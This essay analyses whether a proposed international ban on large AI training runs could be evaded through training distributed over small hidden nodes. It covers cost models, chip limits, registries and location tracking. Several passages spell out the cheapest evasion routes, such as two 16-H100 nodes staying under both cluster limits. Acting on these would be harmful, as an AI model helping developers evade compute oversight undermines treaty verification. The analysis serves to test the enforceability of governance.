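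Researchers who study treaty verification had the same worry, but some had larger sites in mind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run on 100,000 H100s split evenly across 20 data centres. If the split raised the cost by 30%, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the assumption that training needs large, visible clusters as "increasingly fragile" and says it could fail within a decade. But a site with 5,000 H100s is still a sizable building that intelligence services would have some chance of finding. Rahman asked whether a run could be split across sites with only 16 H100s each.

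### How the model works

Rahman imagines a well-funded developer training illegally while its government, or a coalition of governments, searches for such runs using satellites, power records and inspections. No node may have more computing power than 16 H100s. The nodes communicate over ordinary 100 Mbps internet connections with a delay of a tenth of a second, and the run may last up to 740 days. He models only pre-training, since it is the hardest phase to distribute.

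His simulator starts with the number of operations that the chips perform for training, and then makes two deductions:

raw compute × efficiency factor = local-equivalent compute

local-equivalent compute × size penalty = effective compute

The efficiency factor combines all the losses from spreading the run across nodes. Local-equivalent compute is therefore the compute a single cluster would have needed to train the same model equally well.

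The size penalty accounts for limited memory, which leaves the model too small for its training budget. Any amount of compute has a best balance between model size and amount of training text, which Rahman takes from the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law. His figures imply about 26 tokens per parameter. The penalty converts the undersized model's result into the compute that a well-balanced run would have needed to match it.

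A law that counts FLOP would normally use raw compute, the first quantity, but the model's quality depends on the last. Rahman's main results use local-equivalent compute, which lies between the two, and some of his conclusions look different under another measure.

The assumed connection speed is not especially generous. Reaching 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute costs about $31 million in hardware at 100 Mbps, and about the same at the average American home upload speed of 57 Mbps. At the Chinese average of 47 Mbps, it costs $34 million. The cost rises to $119 million at 30 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps, and falls to $13 million at 1 Gbps. Latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel.

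### Why a ban makes long runs worthwhile

Companies today would not spend two years on one training run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explained why with a simple model. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline, and that the compute available for a given budget grows at a steady rate g. Someone who starts L years before the deadline trains for longer but has to buy older chips. The total compute is proportional to

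L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. The faster chips improve, the later the developer should start. Better algorithms and growing budgets also reward waiting, so the best length becomes

L = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + budget growth).

At recent rates of progress, Rahman gets about four and a half months. A ban would change the calculation. The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain, so an evader would lose less by using old chips and old methods. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that under the ban chips would improve by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and budgets by 3%. As continuous rates these are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, so

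L = 1 ÷ 0.493 ≈ 2.03 years, or 740 days.

The limit is less strict than it appears. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to 20% a year, the same formula would give 3.7 years, so a ban that slows research more also makes long hidden runs more attractive. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong notes that developers regularly save their runs and can resume them with improved methods, which would let a run continue past the point where it would be obsolete under the formula. Epoch AI has dropped budget growth from its own estimate, because developers can add new chips to a run that has already started, and this gives a limit of about nine months at today's pace. Under Rahman's assumptions for a ban, the change makes little difference because budgets grow by only 3% a year, and the limit is about 2.2 years.

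The formula gives how long a run is worth continuing, but the evader also has to stay hidden for that long. Rahman acknowledges that the longer an operation lasts, the more chances informants and inspectors have to find it. A developer who wants to finish sooner needs more nodes, which also makes discovery more likely.

### Breaking the limit with two nodes

The smallest case uses 32 H100s in two nodes of 16. It is simple enough to check by hand. The chips can perform about 1,980 trillion operations per second each in the 8-bit format, and 740 days is about 6.4 × 10^7 seconds. Rahman's result requires the chips to achieve about 40% of their peak speed:

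32 × 1,980 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 6.4 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

The efficiency factor for two nodes is 0.80, which leaves 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each node trains its own copy of a 91-billion-parameter model on about 3 trillion tokens in all. This is close to the ideal balance between model size and data, so the size penalty removes only another 2%. The same 40% also reproduces his results for networks of 34 and 625 nodes. That figure is reasonable, and slightly lower than the 50% the drafters of the ban used to set the cluster limit.

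The chips cost $800,000 at $25,000 each. Rahman roughly doubles this to cover the servers and the rest of the cluster, for a total of $1.6 million. He does not include electricity or staff.

Distributed training contributes little in this case. One node would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days, or 10^24 at 50% of peak speed. The drafters considered a two-year run impractical. If it is practical, the draft has almost no safety margin, and a developer only has to connect a second node to exceed 10^24.

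The result depends on the two-year duration. Rahman writes that his networks would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins" even in six months, but this is wrong for the smallest one, which would reach only 3 × 10^23. If efficiency falls with the number of nodes as it does in his other cases, a developer would need roughly nine or ten nodes, costing $8 million to $9 million, to reach 10^24 in six months. That is still little money for a company or a government, although ten sites are harder to hide than two.

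### Larger networks

The table shows Rahman's cheapest network for each of five targets. The raw compute and the amount of text follow from his other figures.

| Target | Network | Hardware cost | Raw compute (FLOP) | Local-equivalent compute | Effective compute | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI training limit, 10^24 | 2 nodes of 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3 trillion |
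| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 nodes of 16 GH200s | $6.3 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 trillion |
| 10^25 | 34 nodes of 16 GH200s | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 28 trillion |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 nodes of 50 A100s | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 166 trillion |
| 10^26 | 4,706 nodes of 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 235 trillion |

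Two of the targets come from laws already in force. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26. Neither law bans training, so companies have little reason today to spend billions to avoid them. Rahman expects that to change if regulation becomes a real obstacle. MIRI, summarizing his paper, calls the costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for those with a strong enough motive.

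The middle rows use chips with a lot of memory for their speed. The GH200 is as fast as an H100 but has up to 144 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The A100 is older and slower, so 50 of them count as fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, but they have more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s. The extra memory lets each node train a larger model. MIRI's original cluster limit was based only on speed, so it allowed both types of node. MIRI later added a memory limit for this reason.

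In the 10^26 case, each pair of H100 nodes shares one copy of the model and has to exchange results constantly over slow connections. The chips evidently spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Rahman's figures imply that they work at only about 2.7% of their peak speed, compared with 40% in the networks where every node has its own copy. When he lowers the connection speed to 10 Mbps in a similar network, the implied figure falls to about 0.4%.

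The number of sites also matters for enforcement. The largest network in the table has fewer than 5,000 nodes, and a network of just two can train above the draft's limit. MIRI's blog post about the research, published a month before the paper, says instead that an evader would need "tens of thousands of nodes", each with technicians to install and maintain it, and could not hope to keep all the technicians quiet.

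### Where the estimates go beyond the evidence

The 34-node network has about twice as many copies of the model as any experiment Rahman used to fit his simulator, and ten times as many parameters. The 625-node network has 39 times as many copies, and the largest has about 150 times as many. Drift between copies causes most of the loss in the large networks, and nobody has measured it near that scale.

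He says that his extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and one test supports him. In his simulator, he first assumed that nodes could compress their updates 16-fold. Covenant-72B then achieved 146-fold compression with little apparent loss, so he raised the figure to 150. But Covenant-72B used about 20 nodes per round, too few to confirm an estimate for hundreds of nodes. Under more cautious assumptions about networks that split each copy of the model across eight nodes, his estimate of effective compute at 2,000 nodes falls by 49%.

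The size penalty is uncertain too. The scaling law behind it was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman applies it to runs more than a hundred times larger, in which the model is trained on as much as 51 times the ideal amount of text. He notes that the resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

The assumption about data favours the evader more clearly. Rahman assumes the developer never runs out of good text and never has to repeat any. He describes the largest cases as needing "tens of trillions" of tokens, but his figures for compute and model size imply 166 trillion for the 625-node network and 235 trillion for the largest. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion. He accepts that even tens of trillions would be more than anyone has assembled from the open web. The developer could repeat text, with diminishing returns, but the simulator leaves out this loss. The two-node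 case needs only 3 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text is not a serious objection to it.

Rahman also assumes that every node finishes on time. This assumption matters less, because Decoupled DiLoCo and similar methods can continue when some nodes are slow or fail.

### Would the hidden models match the frontier?

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold, but his own figures suggest something weaker. His largest network costs $3.8 billion and takes two years to reach an effective compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the estimate he quotes for GPT-4, a model from March 2023. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could have completed more than 20 runs of that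 size in a month, so it would have needed about a day and a half to match the hidden network's total.

Adding nodes also brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 34 nodes to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but effective compute by only 3.3. However, Rahman chose the cheapest network for each level of local-equivalent compute, so a developer who cared about model quality could probably do better with a different design.

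Frontier training runs have grown since GPT-4. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is about 60 times the effective compute of Rahman's largest network.

But some leading models seem to need much less. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), says these included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, and calls the disclosure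 "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

The disclosure makes Rahman's conclusion more plausible than his comparison with GPT-4 suggests. If a model near the frontier used, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, his largest network would fall short by a factor of about 2.4. The network still couldn't match that model, because Anthropic also has unpublished algorithms and data. Rahman cites an estimate that algorithms have been getting three times more efficient each year, which amounts to a factor of 27 over three years. A hidden run with 2026 methods should therefore produce a much better model than GPT-4, but if it relied on published methods, it would probably remain behind the companies.

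Effective compute also does not cover everything that makes a model capable. Rahman derives it from the loss at the end of pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it therefore does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. An evader could do this reinforcement learning too, and it is easier to distribute than pre-training.

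### Breaking the limit is easier than gaining from it

The claim that a developer could secretly pass 10^24 FLOP hardly depends on the uncertain parts of the model. Two nodes would be enough, and in experiments by Charles and colleagues, training on two nodes performed as well as ordinary training at up to 10 billion parameters. Rahman assumes a 20% loss. If the true efficiency were half his estimate, four nodes would still be enough, at a cost of about $3.2 million. Covenant-72B has already reached half the limit by training over the internet, with nodes only slightly larger than the draft allows.

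At 10^25 operations the case is weaker but still good. The network has more copies than the experiments covered and needs about twice as much text as DeepSeek-V3 used. But the 34 nodes would perform 2.7 × 10^25 raw operations, so they would break a limit of 10^25 raw operations even if the model turned out worse than Rahman expects. Above 10^25, his costs and node counts are rough guesses, and the claim about frontier models goes further than his results.

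A developer who breaks the limit also needs to gain something from it, and anyone can already download many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. After two years of secret training, the owner of the two-node network would have a model trained with less than half the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which has been freely available since December 2024. Even Rahman's largest network has less effective compute than was used to train Llama 3.1-405B, which he describes as the largest published open model. To get a better model than those available for free, the developer would need better algorithms or data than their makers had, or would have to start from one of them and improve it.

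## The view that distributed training will stay too small to matter

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, reviewed the research on training over ordinary internet connections in December 2025 and concluded that a frontier-sized run is technically feasible. But he doubts that the people who train this way will gather enough chips for one this decade. If small networks can never produce a model that matters, a ban could ignore them and concentrate on large data centres.

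### A thousandfold gap

The largest training runs over the internet in Sevilla's review used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4. He does not attribute this gap to slow connections. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit updates. If its nodes had used 4-bit updates and sent only a quarter of the numbers, the same connections could have supported a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, here about 64-fold. Training while the updates are in transit would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together these changes would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla expects some of the techniques to fail at scale or in combination, but thinks there are enough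 of them that connection speed won't be the main obstacle.

Decentralized networks are short of chips. The largest active network Sevilla found was Templar, which Covenant AI used to train Covenant-72B. He put its speed at 9 × 10^17 effective FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens to hundreds of thousands. But the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents when Sevilla wrote, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Many of the rest probably sit idle for long periods, but a decentralized network could use them only if their owners offered them.

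Training runs over the internet have grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. Sevilla doubts that the faster trend can last that long, and he uses two older networks to estimate where it might stop.

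The lower estimate comes from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days, a training network of that speed would reach

2.43 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is similar to GPT-4. The higher estimate comes from Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Networks might therefore manage between 50 and 5,000 times as much compute as the largest runs so far.

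Sevilla says growth at the current rate could last three to six years before reaching these ceilings, but his figures imply less. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Either way, the networks would stop growing so fast well before 2031, which supports his conclusion. The ceilings are loose analogies. Folding@home peaked in 2020, and the same number of volunteers would own faster chips today. Bitcoin grew because mining paid, and training networks may never pay as well.

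### Growth has slowed since the forecast

No internet run of about 10^25 FLOP has appeared, which is the size a 20-fold increase during 2026 would have produced. Covenant-72B is still the largest, with eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which dates from the end of 2024. Eightfold growth in two years is less than threefold a year, so if frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap has widened. This growth rate is based on only two runs, and one large project could change it. The gap may also be smaller than Sevilla thought, because he measured it from Grok 4, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

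Templar itself broke up. It ran on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for contributing to AI projects. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI left Bittensor in April and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off the project's payments and abandoning its infrastructure without consent. Steeves responded publicly but did not address the accusations.

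Steeves replaced Templar with a new project, Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes his promise to "train 1 Trillion" parameters. By August the project had produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the method as a contest in which participants took the current best model, trained it further on their own hardware and submitted the result. A submission became the new best model if it predicted text measurably better, which happened 203 times in 70 days. Dendrite Holdings gives no figure for the total compute, and perhaps nobody has one, since everyone trained privately.

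The model scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. The developers have not documented the training data or said whether anyone checked it for test questions, so the score may be inflated. If the score is accurate, the amount of compute a network can gather is a poor guide to the quality of its models.

Other projects have set records without using more compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a 100-billion-parameter model, larger than Covenant-72B. The company Macrocosmos divided its layers among individual A100 chips in five data centres. But the run used only 48 chips for two days and stopped after 1.1 billion tokens to save money. It took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 700 times less than Covenant-72B and far below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. Pluralis gathered more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards for a public run,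 but the model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

### The argument from visible construction

In March 2025, Transformer reported a different argument from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance. They said that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of compute, and by sharing that information they could catch a customer who split a run between providers. Anyone building in secret would need either sites too large to hide or smaller sites joined by so much fibre-optic cable that the construction would be easy to see.

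Companies that exchange gradients at every step would still need dedicated cable, which they could hardly lay in secret. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would need 4,800 kilometres of cable carrying 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. A company could easily afford the network, which would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

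Low-communication training has removed this obstacle for smaller runs. The largest model trained with DiLoCo that the Transformer article could cite had 10 billion parameters. A year later, Lidin and colleagues reported training one with 72 billion over ordinary internet connections. The hidden networks in Rahman's modeling also use such connections, so their owners would not have to lay cable. In the Transformer article, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Nine months later, Epoch AI considered it likely to be feasible.

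Heim and Pilz are still right that few companies could train a frontier model. But Rahman's smallest hidden network has 32 H100s, which fill four standard servers, and far more than a dozen organizations own that many. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might remove the need for large sites and new cable, and INTELLECT-2 soon showed that hundreds of scattered nodes could do most of the computation for reinforcement learning.

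### Far behind the frontier, close to the limit

Sevilla compares the networks with companies whose runs get larger every year, but a ban would set a fixed limit, which is 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft. Grok 4 used about 500 times that much compute, so a run 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4 already uses half the limit. If internet runs stayed 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs, and frontier runs grew fivefold a year, internet runs would pass the limit in about five months. Even the lower of Sevilla's two ceilings is 20 times the limit.

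A training run of 10^24 FLOP is now modest enough for a university project. In August 2026, researchers led from Stanford began training Marin 535B, an open model, in a single cluster. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that they planned to use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months, on 11 racks of NVIDIA chips. Those racks amount to about 1,800 H100-equivalents by Rahman's hardware figures. Under the MIRI draft, the cluster would be illegal unless its owner registered it, and the run would use almost three times the compute allowed, even though it would not be considered a frontier run.

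At the speed that Epoch AI reports for Templar, reaching the limit would take

10^24 ÷ (9 × 10^17 FLOP per second) ≈ 1.1 million seconds,

or about 13 days. That speed looks too high, however. Lidin and colleagues state that each participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step and took 30 steps per round. A round lasted about 1,270 seconds, including communication. With the maximum of 20 participants, the speed was

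6 × 72 × 10^9 × (20 × 30 × 192 × 2,048) ÷ 1,270 ≈ 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second,

about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. Twenty nodes with eight B200s each could not reach 9 × 10^17 even at their full 16-bit speed, which is about 3.6 × 10^17. Some participants had more chips than that, and Epoch AI may have counted computers whose updates the program did not use, but neither source explains the difference.

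| Computers | FLOP per second | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, from its batch sizes | 8 × 10^16 | 5 months |
| Marin's 11 racks, as planned | 3.5 × 10^17 | 1 month |
| Templar, according to Epoch AI | 9 × 10^17 | 13 days |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 5 days |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta | 3 × 10^20 | 1 hour |

The lower speed estimate is more consistent with the run's dates. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, the run started on 12 September 2025, and the finished model appeared in March 2026. The run therefore performed half the operations the limit allows in at most six months, with interruptions and fewer participants than the organizers wanted. At the lower speed, a network could perform 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit, in the two years that Rahman allows an evader.

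A ban would also change the frontier that Sevilla uses for comparison. If everyone else obeyed, a network that exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit would be doing the largest new training run in the world, though older models might still be better. Sevilla expects the leading companies to avoid internet training because they can build more efficient data centres. Under a ban they could no longer use those data centres for large runs, so a company determined to continue would have a reason to train over the internet despite the inefficiency.

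Sevilla writes that even small networks limit which models a government can regulate, at least if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres.

### Public networks under a ban

Supporters of a ban can reply that these networks would not survive it. Covenant AI advertised for participants, and anyone could join by creating an online storage folder and posting on a public blockchain its location and a key to read it. All updates passed through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. The whole network would be illegal under MIRI's definition of a cluster, and investigators could start from its public records.

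The dispute over Templar suggests such a network may be less decentralized than it looks. If Covenant AI's account is accurate, one man could stop the payments that kept people contributing. The price of Bittensor's currency fell 15% within two hours after the company left. A coalition of governments could do much more damage by banning exchanges from trading the currency, since many participants would have little reason to continue without pay.

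This reply is weaker against the fully decentralized networks that worry Kryś and colleagues, because those networks would have no organizer to stop. But people who supply eight-chip servers for money would still risk prosecution and the loss of expensive hardware.

But if open networks would close under a ban, their size is weak evidence of whether someone could evade it. Folding@home grew until it ran out of willing volunteers, whereas a company or government training in secret needs only money, chips and employees who keep quiet. At Rahman's prices, hardware equal to 20 of Covenant's standard nodes would cost about $18 million, which is very little for a state. The difficulty would be acquiring and running the chips unnoticed, and the growth of public networks provides no evidence of how hard that would be.

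Sevilla's forecast is therefore convincing if "matter" means rivaling the leading companies' largest models before 2030, and the slow growth in 2026 makes it even less likely that volunteers will train such a model. But the forecast is no reason to expect internet training to stay below 10^24 FLOP, because an open network has already come within a factor of about two of that. It also doesn't show that models from small networks will be safe. Sevilla expects better algorithms and chips to keep these models from falling far behind in ability, and a fixed limit on FLOP would allow more capable models each time the algorithms improved.

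## The view that limited controls can close the gap

MIRI thinks its ban would be enforceable despite small hidden nodes. In April 2026 it summarized Rahman's findings, changed one definition in the draft agreement, and argued that the new wording closes the loophole. MIRI thinks that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections, combined with this change, make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a distributed run secret. Rahman argues more cautiously that several measures together would restore governments' ability to find such networks, though he does not expect any single measure to stop a determined state.

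Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are also optimistic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they describe six layers of verification that rival states could use to check each other's compliance: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so an evader would have to defeat all six. But they had in mind large operations, with thousands of chips running for months, whereas Rahman's smallest network has 32 chips. They also expect that evaders could get around the three hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

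### Limiting memory as well as speed

The draft's cluster limit originally counted only computing speed, not memory. Rahman found the same gap in every earlier proposal, including the American executive order of 2023, which covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's amendment requires owners to register any group of chips that is faster than 16 H100s combined or has more accelerator memory than they do (1,280 gigabytes).

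The amendment targets chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed, such as the A100 and the GH200. The table shows how many chips of each type an owner could keep in one place without registering them, based on Rahman's hardware figures.

| Chip | Speed limit only | Speed and memory limits |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 7 | 6 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 16 | 8 |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 |
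| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 10 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 13 |

A node's memory limits the size of the model it can train, because the node usually has to hold the whole model. Rahman estimates that the largest model that fits on an unregistered node has 240 billion parameters before the amendment and 91 billion after it. A developer with more compute than a 91-billion-parameter model can use efficiently has to train that model for too long or split a larger one across several nodes, and both waste compute.

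How much this hurts depends on the size of the run. At the ideal ratio of about 26 tokens per parameter, a well-balanced run for a model with N parameters takes

6 × N × 26N = 156 × N² FLOP.

At 10^24 FLOP, the ideal model has 80 billion parameters and fits on a node that complies with both limits. At 10^25 FLOP, it has about 250 billion parameters and no longer fits. Training a 91-billion-parameter model with that much compute would take 18 trillion tokens, almost eight times the ideal amount for a model of that size. The memory limit therefore makes large secret models worse or more expensive, but it has almost no effect on a run that barely exceeds the training limit.

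Rahman expects few ordinary owners to notice the change. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit, and the graphics cards in rendering farms use a different kind of memory that does not count. But more owners will notice as hardware improves. A single server with eight B200s, the standard node in Covenant-72B, exceeds both limits. A university with 20 old A100s would also have to register them, although together they are only as fast as six H100s.

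### What the memory limit stops

Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to run about five times as many nodes to get an equally good model. According to his paper, the limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%, while according to MIRI's blog post from a month earlier, the change "nearly doubles" the cost of training frontier-scale models in secret. Neither shows the calculation. Starting from Rahman's $31 million for 10^25 FLOP, training would cost about $46 million by the paper's figure and about $60 million by the blog post's.

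Five times as many nodes can cost only 50% more if each node is much smaller. Five nodes of 16 A100s contain 80 chips, 60% more than one node of 50 chips. However, an evader who cared only about reaching 10^25 FLOP could use H100s instead. At Rahman's prices, $46 million buys about 57 nodes of 16 H100s, less than twice the original 34. The fivefold increase is therefore probably a fair estimate for an evader who wants to match a larger model, but too high for one who only wants to pass the threshold.

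The amendment would rule out some of the networks in Rahman's results and leave others untouched:

| Target | Node | Memory per node | Allowed unregistered after the amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI training limit, 10^24 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | No |
| 10^25 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | No |
| 10^26 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | Yes |

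A developer could still carry out the cheapest breach, passing 10^24 FLOP for $1.6 million, because two nodes of exactly 16 H100s stay within both limits. If the coalition lowered the cluster limit to 8 H100s, the developer could divide the same 32 chips among four nodes. The $3.8 billion network would also still work, because its nodes use H100s and each model is already split between two sites.

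Even in the middle cases, the extra cost depends on slow internet connections. At 300 Mbps, Rahman's cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP has 23 nodes of 16 H100s and costs $18.6 million. These nodes comply with the memory limit, so the limit would not raise the cost. The model would be worse, with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute compared with 6.4 × 10^24 for the GH200 network at 100 Mbps, but it would still be well above the training limit. Rahman also notes that a faster connection costs very little compared with the chips.

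The change is still worth making, since it places little burden on honest owners and removes the best hardware for large secret models. But it does not close the loophole, contrary to MIRI's blog post. Rahman's paper more accurately says that the memory limit makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible, and that its main value is making other controls more effective.

### Registering and locating chips

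The owner of two nodes does nothing visibly illegal at either site, so inspectors need a way to see that the sites belong together. A chip registry, in which owners report every AI chip they acquire, sell or scrap, could provide one. If the registry showed that one company held chips at 34 addresses, each just below the cluster limit, officials would have good reason to ask why. The registry would also cover groups of 16 H100s or fewer, which the cluster limit exempts.

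*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends prioritising chip tracking over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. A registry could start with states declaring their chips, and inspectors counting them and installing cameras to make sure none left the building. New chips would enter the registry at the factory. Governments could begin at once if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. MIRI's plan also begins with a count, in which the parties locate "a very large percentage" of existing chips, although an evader needs only a few of the chips they miss.

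Rahman thinks a registry is especially effective against distributed training, because spreading out a run wastes compute and so requires more chips. He estimates that a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP at 100 Mbps costs about three times as much as one on a single cluster. With two nodes, though, only 20% of the compute is lost, so the evader needs few extra chips.

A registry shows where a chip is supposed to be. A server at a known location could check this remotely by sending the chip a random message, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows down the position. The method requires chips that protect their keys well, because anyone who extracted a key could make another device answer in the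 chip's place.

If enough chips had this feature, Rahman argues, it would "preclude distributed training". The chips' replies would lead inspectors to the nodes, and if many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know that something was wrong. This is plausible for a network of thousands of chips, but 32 silent chips might look like ordinary breakdowns. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, and a circle with that radius covers twice the area of Greater London.

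That precision is enough to catch smuggling to another country, the use that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines, but not to find a server room. A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is computing or which other chips it is working with.

### Chip tracking in practice

Rahman's statement that location checks did not exist on current hardware was accurate when he wrote it, but it is no longer quite right. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses communication delays, among other data, to judge whether they are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging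 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News.

The software shows that location checks can work on chips already in use, at least when the owner cooperates. But it covers only a small share of the world's AI chips, and NVIDIA cannot use future sales to pressure someone who already owns a few dozen chips and does not need more.

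Congress may soon make tracking compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. By July 2026, supporters were trying to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval their supporters needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The defence bill has not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for more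 than half a century.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Foster had nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

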